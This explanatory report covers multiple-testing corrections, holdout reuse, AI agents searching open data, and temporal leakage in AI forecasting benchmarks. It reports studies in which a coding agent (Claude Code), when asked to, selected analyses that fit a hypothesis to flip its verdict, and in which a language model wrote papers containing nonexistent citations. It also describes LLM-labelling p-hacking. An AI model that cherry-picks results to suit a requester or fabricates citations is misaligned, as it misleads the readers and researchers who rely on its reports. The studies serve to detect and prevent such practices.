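|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.05 | 80 | 495 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 20% | 0.0007 | 28 | 7 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, q = 5% | 0.00006 | 11 | 0.6 |
| Bonferroni | 0.000005 | 4 | 0.05 |

Bonferroni misses 96 of the 100 real predictors, which may be acceptable if one false alarm would do serious harm. A health office that plans to check each candidate on new data would probably do better with q = 20%, since it could check 35 candidates and would expect 28 of them to be real. More records would help more than changing the rule. With four times as many independent records, Bonferroni would find about 85 of the real predictors.

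### Testing the best of many models

These corrections start from a separate p-value for each test. But a team that has built 30 models usually wants to know whether the best one really beats the baseline. The econometrician Halbert White published a test for this in 2000, known as the reality check.

Suppose a health office scores 30 models on 52 held-out weeks, and the best model's average error is 40 visits a week lower than the baseline's. To see how easily luck could produce a lead of 40, the office builds an artificial year by drawing short runs of consecutive weeks at random from the 52, with repeats allowed, and uses the same weeks for all 30 models. For each model, it subtracts the real year's lead over the baseline from the artificial year's, which leaves only the part due to the random draw. It records the largest of the 30 results and repeats the process thousands of times. If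 the largest result is 40 or more in 22% of the artificial years, the p-value for the best model is 0.22, which is little evidence that any of the models beats the baseline.

The reality check accounts for similarities between models. Thirty slight variations on one model do well and badly in the same weeks, so the best of them is hardly more likely to look good by luck than a single model would be. Bonferroni would still divide the threshold by 30. With a long enough record, the reality check has at most a 5% chance of declaring a winner when no model beats the baseline. It can be too strict if the office includes very poor models with erratic errors, because these often produce the largest chance result.

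### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Investors can easily backtest thousands of trading strategies and can lose a lot of money by trusting the wrong one, so they have developed corrections that use the number of trials directly. They usually score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe investment, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. A fund that beats the safe rate by an average of 6% a year, with a standard deviation of 12%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. A higher ratio means more return for the same amount of fluctuation.

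A strategy with no skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but its measured ratio will differ from zero by chance, with a standard deviation of about 1/√y over y years. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give the ratio to expect from the best of N independent strategies without skill:

expected best ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))]

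Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is about 0.577 and e is about 2.718. With one year of data, the best of 10 worthless strategies has an expected Sharpe ratio of 1.57. The expected ratio rises to 3.26 for 1,000 strategies and 4.87 for a million. With five years of data, the best of only 45 worthless strategies has an expected ratio of about 1, which many investors would consider good.

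A holdout that nobody has looked at gives a fair test of the chosen strategy, no matter how many others the researcher tried first. Bailey and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that a holdout cannot solve this problem because it ignores the number of trials. Their more practical complaint is that outsiders cannot verify that the holdout went unseen, because the researcher had the whole data set all along. They praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the following six months of data.

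The deflated Sharpe ratio, introduced by Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, tests a strategy against the best result expected from luck instead of against zero. The threshold is

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ) · z(1 − 1/N) + γ · z(1 − 1/(N·e))]

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across all N trials. The deflated ratio is

DSR = Φ[ (SR − SR₀) · √(T − 1) / √(1 − s·SR + (k − 1)/4 · SR²) ]

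SR is the strategy's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for example), and T is the number of periods. The skewness s and kurtosis k correct for lopsided and extreme returns, respectively. Φ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, and the usual requirement is at least 0.95.

Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied the formula to a search by an AI agent that recorded 102 trials on five years of share prices. The best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69. If the agent had tried only that strategy, the threshold would have been zero and the deflated ratio above 0.999. With 102 trials, the threshold was 1.21. The denominator is close to 1 for daily returns, so the deflated ratio was roughly Φ((1.69 − 1.21) × √5) = Φ(1.07) = 0.86, and the strategy failed.

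The threshold rises slowly as the number of trials, N, grows. Gencay calculates that the threshold for a search of 10,000 strategies is only about 1.5 times as high as for a search of 100, if the results are equally spread out. N should be the number of effectively independent trials. Testing a trading rule with a 50-day average and then with a 51-day average adds little to that number, and counting both in full makes the test too strict. Analysts therefore group similar strategies and count the groups, so N depends partly on judgement.

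### The probability of backtest overfitting

The probability of backtest overfitting, or PBO, measures whether choosing the past winner is a sensible way to choose. Gencay's version cuts the record into 16 blocks and considers all 12,870 ways of putting eight blocks in one half and eight in the other. For each split, it finds the strategy that did best in the first half and looks up its rank in the second half. It expresses that rank as ω, a number between 0 for the worst strategy and 1 for the best, and calculates

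λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)]

λ is zero when the winner of the first half is exactly average in the second, and negative when it is worse than average. The PBO is the share of splits in which λ is zero or less. If the strategies have no lasting differences, the winner of one half does no better than the median in the other about half the time or more. In a small search over standard trading rules, Gencay found a PBO of 0.83, so the past winner was usually a poor choice.

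A low PBO does not show that a strategy makes money. The search with 102 trials had a PBO of 0.01, although its best strategy failed the deflated Sharpe test. Most of the other candidates lost money, so the best strategy could easily keep its rank among them without being any good. Calculating the PBO also requires the full returns from every trial, including those dropped after a glance.

### When each step depends on the last

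The methods so far assume that somebody can list the trials. In 2013 the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken used the term "garden of forking paths" to describe a case in which an honest researcher cannot list them, because the researcher ran only one analysis.

Suppose an analyst plots clinic visits against searches for "fever". The weeks around Christmas fit badly, so the analyst leaves them out. Searches seem to run a week ahead of visits, so the analyst uses a one-week lag, and then chooses children's visits because they look less noisy. The analyst runs one test and gets a p-value of 0.03. With two ways to treat Christmas, four possible lags and three age groups, there were 24 possible analyses, and different data could have led to a different one. The p-value is valid only if the analyst would have made the same choices whatever the data looked like. A cautious correction would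 divide the significance threshold by 24, but in a real project nobody knows how many analyses were possible. It is much easier to make the choices before looking at the data.

A holdout avoids the problem only the first time it is used, because the analyst can use each score to shape the next model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues demonstrated the harm in an experiment with pure noise in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label decided by a coin toss. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and exceeded a minimum size, then let up to 500 of them vote on each label. No method could be right more than 50% of the time on new data, but this one scored over 63% on the holdout.

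The reason is that about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass both checks by luck. On the holdout, each of them leans towards the right label by only about 0.015 standard deviations. The 500 leans add up to 7.6, against random variation of about 22 (the square root of 500), which is enough to give the right answer about 63% of the time. Checking each attribute against the holdout was sensible, but it also turned the holdout into training data.

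If an analyst fixes k models in advance and tests them on n records, luck distorts the scores by an amount on the order of √(log k / n). If each model can depend on earlier scores, the distortion can reach √(k/n) in the worst case, according to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019). For 1,000 models and 10,000 records, the distortion is roughly 3 percentage points with fixed models and 30 with dependent ones, ignoring constant factors.

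### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues' remedy is to limit what the analyst learns from the holdout data. Ten yes-or-no answers can lead to at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different paths of analysis. Dividing the significance threshold by 1,024 corrects for all of them, including those the analyst never took. The number of paths grows much more slowly if nearly all the answers are the same. For example, a hundred answers with at most two "no" answers among them can come in only 5,051 different sequences.

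Their main method, Thresholdout, lets the analyst use the training data freely but test models on the holdout only through a program. The program compares a model's average score on the two sets. If the scores differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the program returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the model has not obviously overfitted. If the gap is larger, the program returns the holdout score with noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program returns no more scores.

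Dwork and colleagues prove that Thresholdout's answers stay accurate over a very large number of questions, as long as few of those questions expose overfitting. When they repeated the pure-noise experiment with Thresholdout, it prevented the false 63% accuracy. In another experiment, where 20 of the attributes were weakly linked to the label, the analyst could still use them to build a good model.

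The proof requires far more data than the experiment did. Suppose an analyst asks 1,000 questions, allows for ten that expose overfitting, and wants every answer to be within 5 percentage points of the truth with 95% confidence. Taken literally, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout records. Dwork and colleagues say they did not intend the settings in the proof for direct use, and their experiment worked with 10,000 records. But the theorem also assumes independent records, and a health office has 52 weeks of data that are not independent. For such an office, the reusable holdout is more useful as a principle than as a tool. The principle is to look at the holdout rarely and take as little detail from it as possible.

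### Does reusing a holdout do much harm in practice?

Public machine-learning competitions provide a large natural experiment in reusing test data, and in most of them the reuse did little harm. On the site Kaggle, teams submit predictions for a whole test set. The site immediately scores one part for a public ranking, so teams can adjust their models to it. The score on the other part stays private until the final result. If teams overfit the public part, their scores should be lower on the private part.

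*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores in 120 competitions. In the largest competition scored by accuracy, with 35,247 submissions, the two scores were almost the same. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest of these competitions, the gaps were at most about 1 percentage point, and in one competition the private scores were higher. A stricter statistical test showed more small gaps than chance would explain, so some overfitting probably occurred. Of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, five had clearly larger gaps. One had not split its data properly at random, another drew its data from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private test set of 90 to 209 examples.

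Other studies mostly agree. *Kaggle forecasting competitions* (2020) found no substantial overfitting to reused validation data in six competitions. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated tuning, in which a program tries many settings and keeps the one with the best validation score. In about 60% of runs, it found no sign that this had led to a worse choice. The other 40% or so showed at least some harm, although averaging over many different splits of the data reduced the harm substantially.

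Real competitors do much less damage than the worst case allows, for at least two reasons. Mania and colleagues point out that competitors' models tend to be similar and make the same mistakes, so a thousand submissions amount to far fewer than a thousand independent trials. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, show that a score reveals less when each question has many possible answers. In a true-or-false test, learning that an answer is wrong also reveals the right one, but with a thousand options it rules out only one.

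These results are reassuring for anyone with a large, randomly split test set, and Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum. Most predictions from open data don't have test sets like this. If 30 models each guess at random whether clinic visits will rise or fall, the best will be right about 64% of the time over 52 weeks, compared with about 51% over 10,000 independent cases. The health office should therefore worry about reusing its holdout, even though most Kaggle competitors may not need to.

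### What the corrections cannot fix

All these methods require a complete count of trials. A p-value of 0.002 passes Bonferroni if the office tested 20 search terms, because the limit is 0.0025. If it tested 1,000 terms but reported only 20, the limit should have been 0.00005. Bailey and colleagues complain that financial analysts rarely report the number of trials, which leaves investors unable to judge most backtests.

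Tests by other teams can also affect how likely a reported predictor is to be real. Suppose ten teams independently test the 10,000 predictors from the start of this section, and the public hears about a predictor whenever at least one team finds it significant. Such a predictor has a 2.5% chance of being real under Ioannidis's formula for several teams, down from 14% for one team. Goodman and Greenland correctly object that each team's study is as reliable as before. The chance falls because the public hears only about the significant results, and publishing all ten teams' results would fix this.

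The corrections also need valid p-values, which the usual test does not give for slow-moving series. With 2,000 weeks of data, more than 80% of pairs of unrelated random walks would count as significant even at the Bonferroni threshold for 10,000 tests. The office has to account for trends and seasons before it counts trials.

Finally, these corrections address only false discoveries that arise by chance. A predictor that merely shares the target's seasonal pattern can pass any of these tests. So can a leaked predictor, as Gencay confirmed by planting a strategy that had access to the next day's prices. The corrections also cannot account for a change in the data source, which may happen years after the test. Even the strictest correction for 50 million queries would not have protected Google Flu Trends from later changes in searching.

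## What changes when AI agents do the searching?

AI agents run far more trials than people do, and they make it easier for everyone involved to lose count. An agent here is a program built around a language model that writes and runs its own analysis code, reads the results and chooses what to try next. It can test dozens of predictors before its user sees any results, then draft a paper about the best one. Corrections for false discovery need a full count of trials, which the user and the reader may both lack. But an agent can also log every trial automatically, which human analysts seldom do. Controlled experiments give good evidence on both points. Formulaic findings from open data have clearly surged in published research, but researchers have mostly inferred AI's part in the surge.

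### Hundreds of papers from one health survey

The target for each two-year round of the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is to interview and examine about 10,000 people. Its latest release has more than 700 variables, and free software packages load the data into an analysis program. Anyone with a working script can produce a new study by changing the predictor and the disease.

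Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025), in *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, searched for papers with titles describing an association in NHANES data, and kept the 341 that linked a single predictor to a health condition. An average of four a year appeared from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in 2024 up to 9 October. Their search was deliberately narrow, whereas a simple search for NHANES in PubMed, an index of medical papers, found 4,926 papers from 2023 and 7,876 from 2024.

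Hundreds of papers that each test one predictor add up to one large search, even though each paper on its own seems to need no correction for multiple tests. Depression was the most studied condition, with 28 papers that each reported a significant link. Suchak and colleagues pooled the 28 p-values and applied the strict version of the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the one that allows for any dependence between tests. Only 13 of the links remained significant.

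That number depends heavily on the version of the procedure. The ordinary version would have kept all 28, because it keeps every result when the largest p-value is below 0.05, as it was here. But 28 is too low a count, because it includes only tests that succeeded and were published. Suppose researchers had tried 700 variables unrelated to depression. About 35 would have had p-values below 0.05, but probably no more than one or two below 0.001. Of the 28 published links, 12 were below 0.001, so most of those are probably real associations, whatever their cause. The 15 that failed had p-values between 0.008 and 0.044, and a search of that size could easily have produced them all by chance.

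The choice of years adds more hidden trials. Fourteen of the papers used the same index of inflammation, calculated from blood cell counts, and ten of them analysed only some of the available years. Two tested the index against diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the data ran from 1999 to 2020. The ten surveys from 1999 to 2018 give an analyst 55 different runs of consecutive surveys to choose from. Many of those runs overlap, but they still give a weak link several chances to pass a statistical test. Some authors may have had ordinary reasons for their choice, such as a control variable missing from certain years. Suchak and colleagues say nobody can tell from outside which papers were based on a hypothesis chosen after the results were known.

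The surge extends well beyond one survey. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, examined 36 health data sources. For the 31 with enough history to model, they fitted a trend to the yearly number of papers using each source up to 2022 and compared the forecast with the actual counts. In 2025, nine sources exceeded the upper limit of the 95% forecast range, when about one would be expected to by chance. Papers using those nine sources rose from 7,655 in 2022 to 23,005 in 2025, 11,577 more than the trend predicted. Papers mentioning genomics, the comparison group, grew by a factor of only 1.4.

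One of the nine is the US Food and Drug Administration's database of suspected drug side effects. The number of papers using it grew by a factor of 5.6. People file these reports voluntarily, and the database does not record how many patients took a drug without trouble, so it cannot show how common a side effect is or whether the drug caused it. A search through thousands of drug and symptom pairs will still find some that occur together unusually often, and a paper about one of them could scare patients off a useful medicine.

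The figure of 11,577 is rough because each trend is based on nine yearly counts. Spick and colleagues did not review the papers individually, so the figure does not measure their quality. They also accept that some of the growth had legitimate causes, such as new data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

### How much of the surge is due to AI?

Both studies infer AI use, without measuring it in any paper, because the rise began around the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the papers look alike. For example, among papers using a US database of death statistics, the share with "trends" in the title rose from 20% to 69% in three years.

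Other explanations fit these facts too. Ready-made software had already removed much of the work. Paper mills, which sell mass-produced manuscripts to researchers who need publications, also have a use for templates. Authors' locations changed abruptly as well. In the NHANES sample, 2 of the 25 papers up to 2020 had a primary author based in China, compared with 292 of the 316 after that. Growth in papers using the death statistics was concentrated in Pakistan, while growth in papers using TriNetX, a commercial network of patient records, was concentrated in the United States. If language models alone explained the surge, it should have been more even across countries. The pattern looks more like templates spreading among people under similar pressure to publish, with AI reducing the work each paper takes. Spick and colleagues say they cannot distinguish paper mills from individuals working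 with a language model.

### What publishers did about it

Two large publishers, PLOS and Frontiers, stopped considering papers based on NHANES data alone. Authors must now add an experiment or data of their own, according to *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* (Ide and Nakayama, 2026). The editor of PLOS One said the journal's rejection rate for such papers had risen from 40% to 94%.

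Checking a link in a second data source is a good way to catch chance findings, because a link that passed a 5% significance test by luck has only a 1 in 40 chance of passing again in the same direction. The check is weak when the link comes from a hidden common cause. For example, people in poor health may go outdoors less, and so get less vitamin D, and may also be more depressed. Low vitamin D could then go with depression in any survey, whether or not one affects the other.

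A rule about one survey may also shift the search to other data sets. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, warned that authors would move on once they had exhausted NHANES. Later figures partly support this. Papers on drug side effects departed from their earlier trend in 2024, a year after NHANES papers did, and papers using death statistics surged most in 2025. But Spick and colleagues saw no obvious sign that authors were abandoning the earlier sources.

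Ide and Nakayama worry that a 94% rejection rate also shuts out honest exploratory work. They point to Japanese surveys whose organizers share data only with collaborators. Suchak and colleagues suggest a lighter control, in which data providers give each project a number that its papers must cite. Readers could then count the projects, but not the tests within each one. Registration alone probably won't stop mass production, since two of the nine surging sources, a Chinese survey of older people and a US database of intensive care records, already required an application or credentials.

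### Agents that search where there is nothing to find

To measure how often an agent's search produces a false result, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration*, made data with no effect in them. They took real records, such as beer ratings and racing results, and randomly assigned each user or driver to a "treatment" that did nothing, so any significant effect was false. Published papers cannot provide this measurement because nobody knows which of their findings are false.

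Eleven language models each analysed 240 of these experiments. In each one, the model had ten rounds to choose which facts about people's past behaviour to adjust for. Such adjustment is legitimate and can make an estimate more precise. After each round the model saw the estimated effect and its p-value, and at the end it told an imaginary product team whether the effect was significant. The models reported a false effect in 9.6% to 12.5% of experiments, depending on the model, while a valid test would do so in 5%.

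In a second version, which He and colleagues call Lock Before Reveal, the data arrived in ten batches. The model had to commit to its analysis of each batch before seeing it, but could use the results to improve its analysis of the next one. The rate of false effects fell to between 5.4% and 7.9%.

On average, the models reported false effects 11.1% of the time with free searching and 6.8% with locking. But their first analyses, which they chose before seeing any results, also gave false effects 7.5% of the time. The ideal rate is 5%, so the tests were slightly too lenient, and searching raised the error rate by about half. He and colleagues say searching doubled the error rate, which is true only relative to the ideal 5%.

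Ten independent tests would have produced at least one false effect 40% of the time. The rate here was much lower because the models could change only the adjustment, and ten slightly different analyses of one experiment usually agree. An agent searching open data can also change the outcome, the years and the group of people, so its error rate could be much higher. The eleven models did not include the strongest available in late 2026, but picking the best of many results raises the chance of a false effect for a stronger model too.

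Locking worked because of the order of the steps. He and colleagues reran all the analyses that the models had proposed under locking, this time on the complete data, and reported the most significant one. The false-effect rate went back up to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

Locking also uses data efficiently. In experiments with a real effect, setting aside three of the ten batches for the search gave confidence intervals 2% to 7% wider than making no adjustment, because the final estimate had less data. Locked searches used every batch and gave intervals 13% to 17% narrower. The proof that locking is unbiased relies on random assignment, which most open data lack, but the timing rule is easy to apply to them. A health office can set this week's formula before this week's count arrives, record the estimate, and only then use the count to improve next week's formula.

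### Choosing the wrong test

An agent can also reach a false conclusion in a single trial if it picks an unsuitable method. *Fisher-R1* (Miao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tests this with P-Bench, a set of 425 problems from published economics and biology papers and from biostatistics teaching materials. Each problem gives an agent a question and a data set but no method, so the agent must choose one, run it and decide whether the result is significant.

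OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, reached the right decision on 92.9% of the easy problems and 58.3% of the hard ones. Random guessing would get about half right, since there are only two possible decisions. When the p-value also had to be close to the reference answer, the scores fell to 64.7% and 30.5%. The hard problems need specialized methods or contain faults such as extreme values. In one, a few unusual tumours made mutation count appear linked to sample purity. GPT-5.4 flagged the outliers but fitted a straight line anyway and reported a highly significant result. A test based on ranks, which limits the influence of extreme values, found no significant link.

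Training helps with this kind of error. Miao and colleagues trained a much smaller model on thousands of simulated problems, rewarding it for p-values close to the correct ones, and it then got 65.8% of the hard problems right. The benchmark may be harsh, because it treats one expert analysis as correct where another might be defensible. It also presents only one hypothesis at a time, so it does not test whether an agent corrects for testing many hypotheses.

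### When a language model makes the data

Many predictions from open data begin by turning text into numbers. A program might label each article in a news archive as being about a protest or not, then use the weekly number of protest articles to predict unrest. If a language model does the labelling, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions also count as trials, and these trials happen before anyone runs a statistical test.

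In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models, which produced 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. The best models led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses, and the smallest for about half. Most of these errors were missed effects. Where the p-value was close to 0.05, the error rate approached 70%.

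Baumann and colleagues found that deliberate abuse was easy. Where human labels showed no significant effect, they could produce one for 94.4% of hypotheses by choosing among the models and a handful of prompt wordings. In 68.3% of cases with a real effect, they could make it significant in the opposite direction. A reader who saw only the chosen set-up would have no reason to doubt the result.

These figures come from 2025 models, and the study treated the result from human labels as the truth, though human labellers also make mistakes. Its advice about false positives is still useful. The false-positive rate was about 10% with only 100 human labels and no machine labels, and 30% to 40% when researchers mixed human and machine labels without correction. Statistical corrections brought the rate for mixed labels down to the intended level, but caused researchers to miss many more real effects.

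### Same estimates, different verdict

A user may not need to push an agent into a biased analysis to get a particular answer. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) found that one agent gave the desired answer with almost no change in its estimates. They tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 teams of researchers had already studied with the same data. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each ran the full analysis 20 times.

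With neutral instructions, Claude Code concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex in 3. Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents that they were social scientists who believed in the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. The estimates barely changed. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose to 5 for Claude Code and 4 for Codex, an increase that could be due to chance.

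The last set of instructions asked for defensible alternative analyses and told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis. Claude Code now reported support in 18 of 20 runs, but the share of its estimates that were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference within the margin of error. The number of Codex runs reporting support rose from 3 to 5, so the effect on verdicts is clear only for Claude Code.

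Claude Code could do this because it ran so many analyses. Under neutral instructions, it produced 53 estimates per run on average, and about ten of those in a typical run favoured the hypothesis. In half of its reports from these neutral runs, it quoted a rule fixed in advance, such as requiring four of six results to be significant. Under the last instructions, it did so in only two reports, and most of the plans contained no criterion. The experiment shows that the agent obeyed a bad request, not that it had a bias of its own. It also shows that a log of estimates is not enough protection, because someone must also decide in advance how the estimates will determine the verdict.

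Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, give a smaller example from NHANES. They asked one agent for evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and another for evidence of no link. The first found that a depression score was 0.045 points lower for every 10 additional units of vitamin D, with a p-value of 0.0006. The second reported no link, with a p-value of 0.855.

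Fa and Culjak call these results conflicting, but the agents used different units. Per 10 units, the second agent's estimate is +0.005, with a 95% range from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's −0.045. The second analysis was less precise and could not rule out the first result. An agent looking for "no link" can therefore succeed by choosing a weak test. Reporting the range along with the verdict would have made the test's weakness clear.

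### Searching for trading signals

Finance has the clearest examples of automated searching. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, built a system that automated both the search for signals and the writing of papers about them. It tested more than 30,000 signals from company accounts, kept the 96 that passed a demanding series of tests, and had a language model write three papers about each. The three papers gave the same signal different names and explained it with different economic theories, and some of their citations were to works that do not exist.

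The two economists disclosed the whole search as a warning. A reader of only one of the 288 papers would have found a theory followed by a test that confirmed it, although the test came first. Researchers call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". A plausible explanation used to be at least modest evidence that an author had thought of the idea before testing it. A language model can now supply one for any result, so it is much weaker evidence.

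In Gencay's search system, the model, either GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5, cannot write code. It assembles strategies from an approved list of parts, and a single program logs every strategy the model tests, so the number of tests is known. As the search goes on, the best score on past data rises, but so does the deflated Sharpe threshold, and in the main results the threshold rose faster.

None of the strategies the models found passed Gencay's checks, in searches of up to 100 candidates on 453 US shares and on 39 funds covering several kinds of asset. Some failed the correction for luck, and others performed far worse on the four or nine years of data that Gencay had held back. Buying and holding the market passed the same checks, which shows that it was possible to pass them.

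A rejected strategy may still have had some value. Measured Sharpe ratios vary so much by chance that a strategy needs a true annual ratio of about 2.5/√y to have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test on y years of data. That is 1.2 for four years and 0.8 for nine. A strategy with a true ratio of 0.5, which many investors would welcome, would need about 25 years of new data for the same chance. Gencay also notes that confirming a modest advantage can take decades. The study is good evidence that these searches found no strategy with a very large advantage, but it could easily have missed a modest one.

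The log did not protect against leakage. Gencay's planted strategy, which used future prices, passed every correction because its Sharpe ratio of 35 was far above any threshold that allows for luck in a hundred trials. To prevent leakage, Gencay left all components that used future prices off the approved list, so the model could not build a strategy with them. Telling a model to avoid future data is much weaker, because it may not identify which columns contain them.

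### Can agents make searches more honest?

The best reply to these worries is that agents make it easier to take precautions that people often neglect. People rarely record every analysis they abandon, and they skip checks that take a week. An agent can log each trial, write its plan before opening the data and run fifty checks overnight at little expense. Gencay's system shows that complete logging is practical.

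A log still covers only the search that produced it. A user can run an agent five times, delete four logs and publish the fifth, unless somebody else keeps the records. The log also leaves out earlier tests by other people that shaped the model's ideas. If the model proposes buying shares that have recently risen, it does so partly because thousands of people have already tested that rule and written about it. The model's training data may also include what happened during the test period, in which case the backtest is not a fair test.

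Fa and Culjak propose using agents' cheap labour to try to refute claims. Every result would come with the best attempts to refute it, and reviewers would use their own agents to challenge the paper. They cite POPPER (Huang and colleagues, 2025), a system that designs a series of tests that a hypothesis should pass if it is true. It converts each test's p-value into an e-value, a score that averages at most 1 if there is no effect to find. Under suitable conditions, the scores from successive tests can be multiplied, and if there is no effect, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. An agent can therefore look at each result before designing the next test, and stop at any point, without raising the rate of false findings above 5%.

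The proposal works best when the person running the checks does not benefit from the answer. An agent told to support a hypothesis could choose tests that the hypothesis is bound to pass, much as Claude Code chose estimates that suited the request. POPPER also works with existing databases, so its tests can share the data's flaws, such as a common season or an unrepresentative sample.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data, works because they cannot yet see the results. But a researcher who uses an existing language model to label text can try every wording of the instructions first, then "preregister" the one that worked. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest committing to a model that does not exist yet. The researcher would publish the full instructions, the test and a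 rule for which future models qualify, then run the analysis on the first qualifying model released.

They tried this on two tasks where the right answer was "no effect". In one, models judged whether peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, had been written by AI. In the other, models read two days of food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories, when neither day was lower on average. A manipulation counted as successful if it moved the result at least 3 percentage points away from the truth in the desired direction. On the next model, the manipulation failed in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues then preregistered their own experiment, in which six of seven set-ups that had worked on the previous model failed on the next. For the models in the study, the median wait for a new release would have been about ten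 days.

The diary result is less impressive than it looks, because a set-up that had passed the 3-point threshold once was hardly more likely than any other to pass again. On the next model, 12 of the 44 manipulations (27%) passed again, compared with about a quarter of all valid results in that task. Most of these manipulations were probably noise, since a result from 100 diary pairs would have to be 9 points off to be statistically significant. Testing the same model on new diaries might have exposed them just as well. In the review task, some set-ups did carry over from one model to the next, since 26% of the results that followed a manipulation passed, compared with about 12% of all results.

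Waiting for the next model protects against errors in the labels but not against a chance match in the data, because a new model would find it again in the same weeks.

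## Do high scores of AI forecasters show skill or memory of the outcome?

A high score on past events can come from skill, memory or both, and the score alone does not show how much each contributed. A language model may have read about an outcome during training, or it may find the outcome through a web search meant to return only older pages. Live tests rule out both because the models answer before the outcomes exist. In live tests in 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as accurately as professional human forecasters, which is strong evidence of skill. The evidence that they can beat betting markets is much weaker.

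### The Brier score

Most tests of AI forecasters use the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (p − y)²

- Forecast of 80%, and the event happens: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Forecast of 80%, and the event does not happen: (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Lower Brier scores are better, and researchers average them over many questions. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, a common baseline. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe. If a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely, answering 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while answering 100% gives 0.30.

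A model that remembers the outcome can answer 0% or 100% and get a perfect score of zero. Language models learn from text written up to a certain date, the training cutoff. Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of 2025 is asked to forecast, as if it were January 2024, whether a country would enter a recession that year. Its training data probably include later articles about layoffs and interest rates, which point to the answer even if none of them mentions the question. This exposure to text or data from after the supposed forecast date is called temporal leakage. Removing what a language model learned in training is much harder than deleting a column of future prices from a trading program.

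### How answers leak into a backtest

Memory is only one of several ways answers can leak into a backtest. Paleka and colleagues describe four, and some would mislead researchers even if the model remembered nothing.

The choice of questions can reveal the outcome. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A researcher building a backtest in 2025 could include the question because she had already died. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could only have been settled by 2025 if the answer was no, and a model can deduce this from the date of the test. Paleka and colleagues found that questions settled early in this way made up at least 3.8% of a 2024 data set by Halawi and colleagues and at least 10% of PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark.

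Questions written from old news reports have a similar fault, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. Daily Oracle, a benchmark built from news articles, asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so a forecaster can guess from the question alone that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such shortcuts to get more than 80% of the benchmark's yes-or-no questions right.

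Search engines can leak answers even when results are restricted by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results restricted to dates before 2020 and got pages about US politics, although the date had no strong link to politics until the attack on the Capitol in 2021. A search for "wuhan" restricted to dates before December 2018 returned results about the city's virology institute, which became famous only with the pandemic. Even old pages can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them by what turned out to matter. Other pages keep their original date after someone updates them, so a preview of a football match may now contain the result.

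In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) saved web search results while prediction-market questions were still open, then repeated the searches for 60 questions after the outcomes were known. Even with date filters on, the search service Exa returned pages that effectively revealed the outcome for 92% of the questions. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.080 with those pages and 0.224 with the saved pages, which came from another service, Tavily. With Tavily's date-filtered results from the repeated searches, it scored 0.137. The 92% is somewhat too high, because the language model that judged which pages leaked also flagged 10% of questions in the results saved before the outcomes were known. The fall in the Brier score does not depend on that judge.

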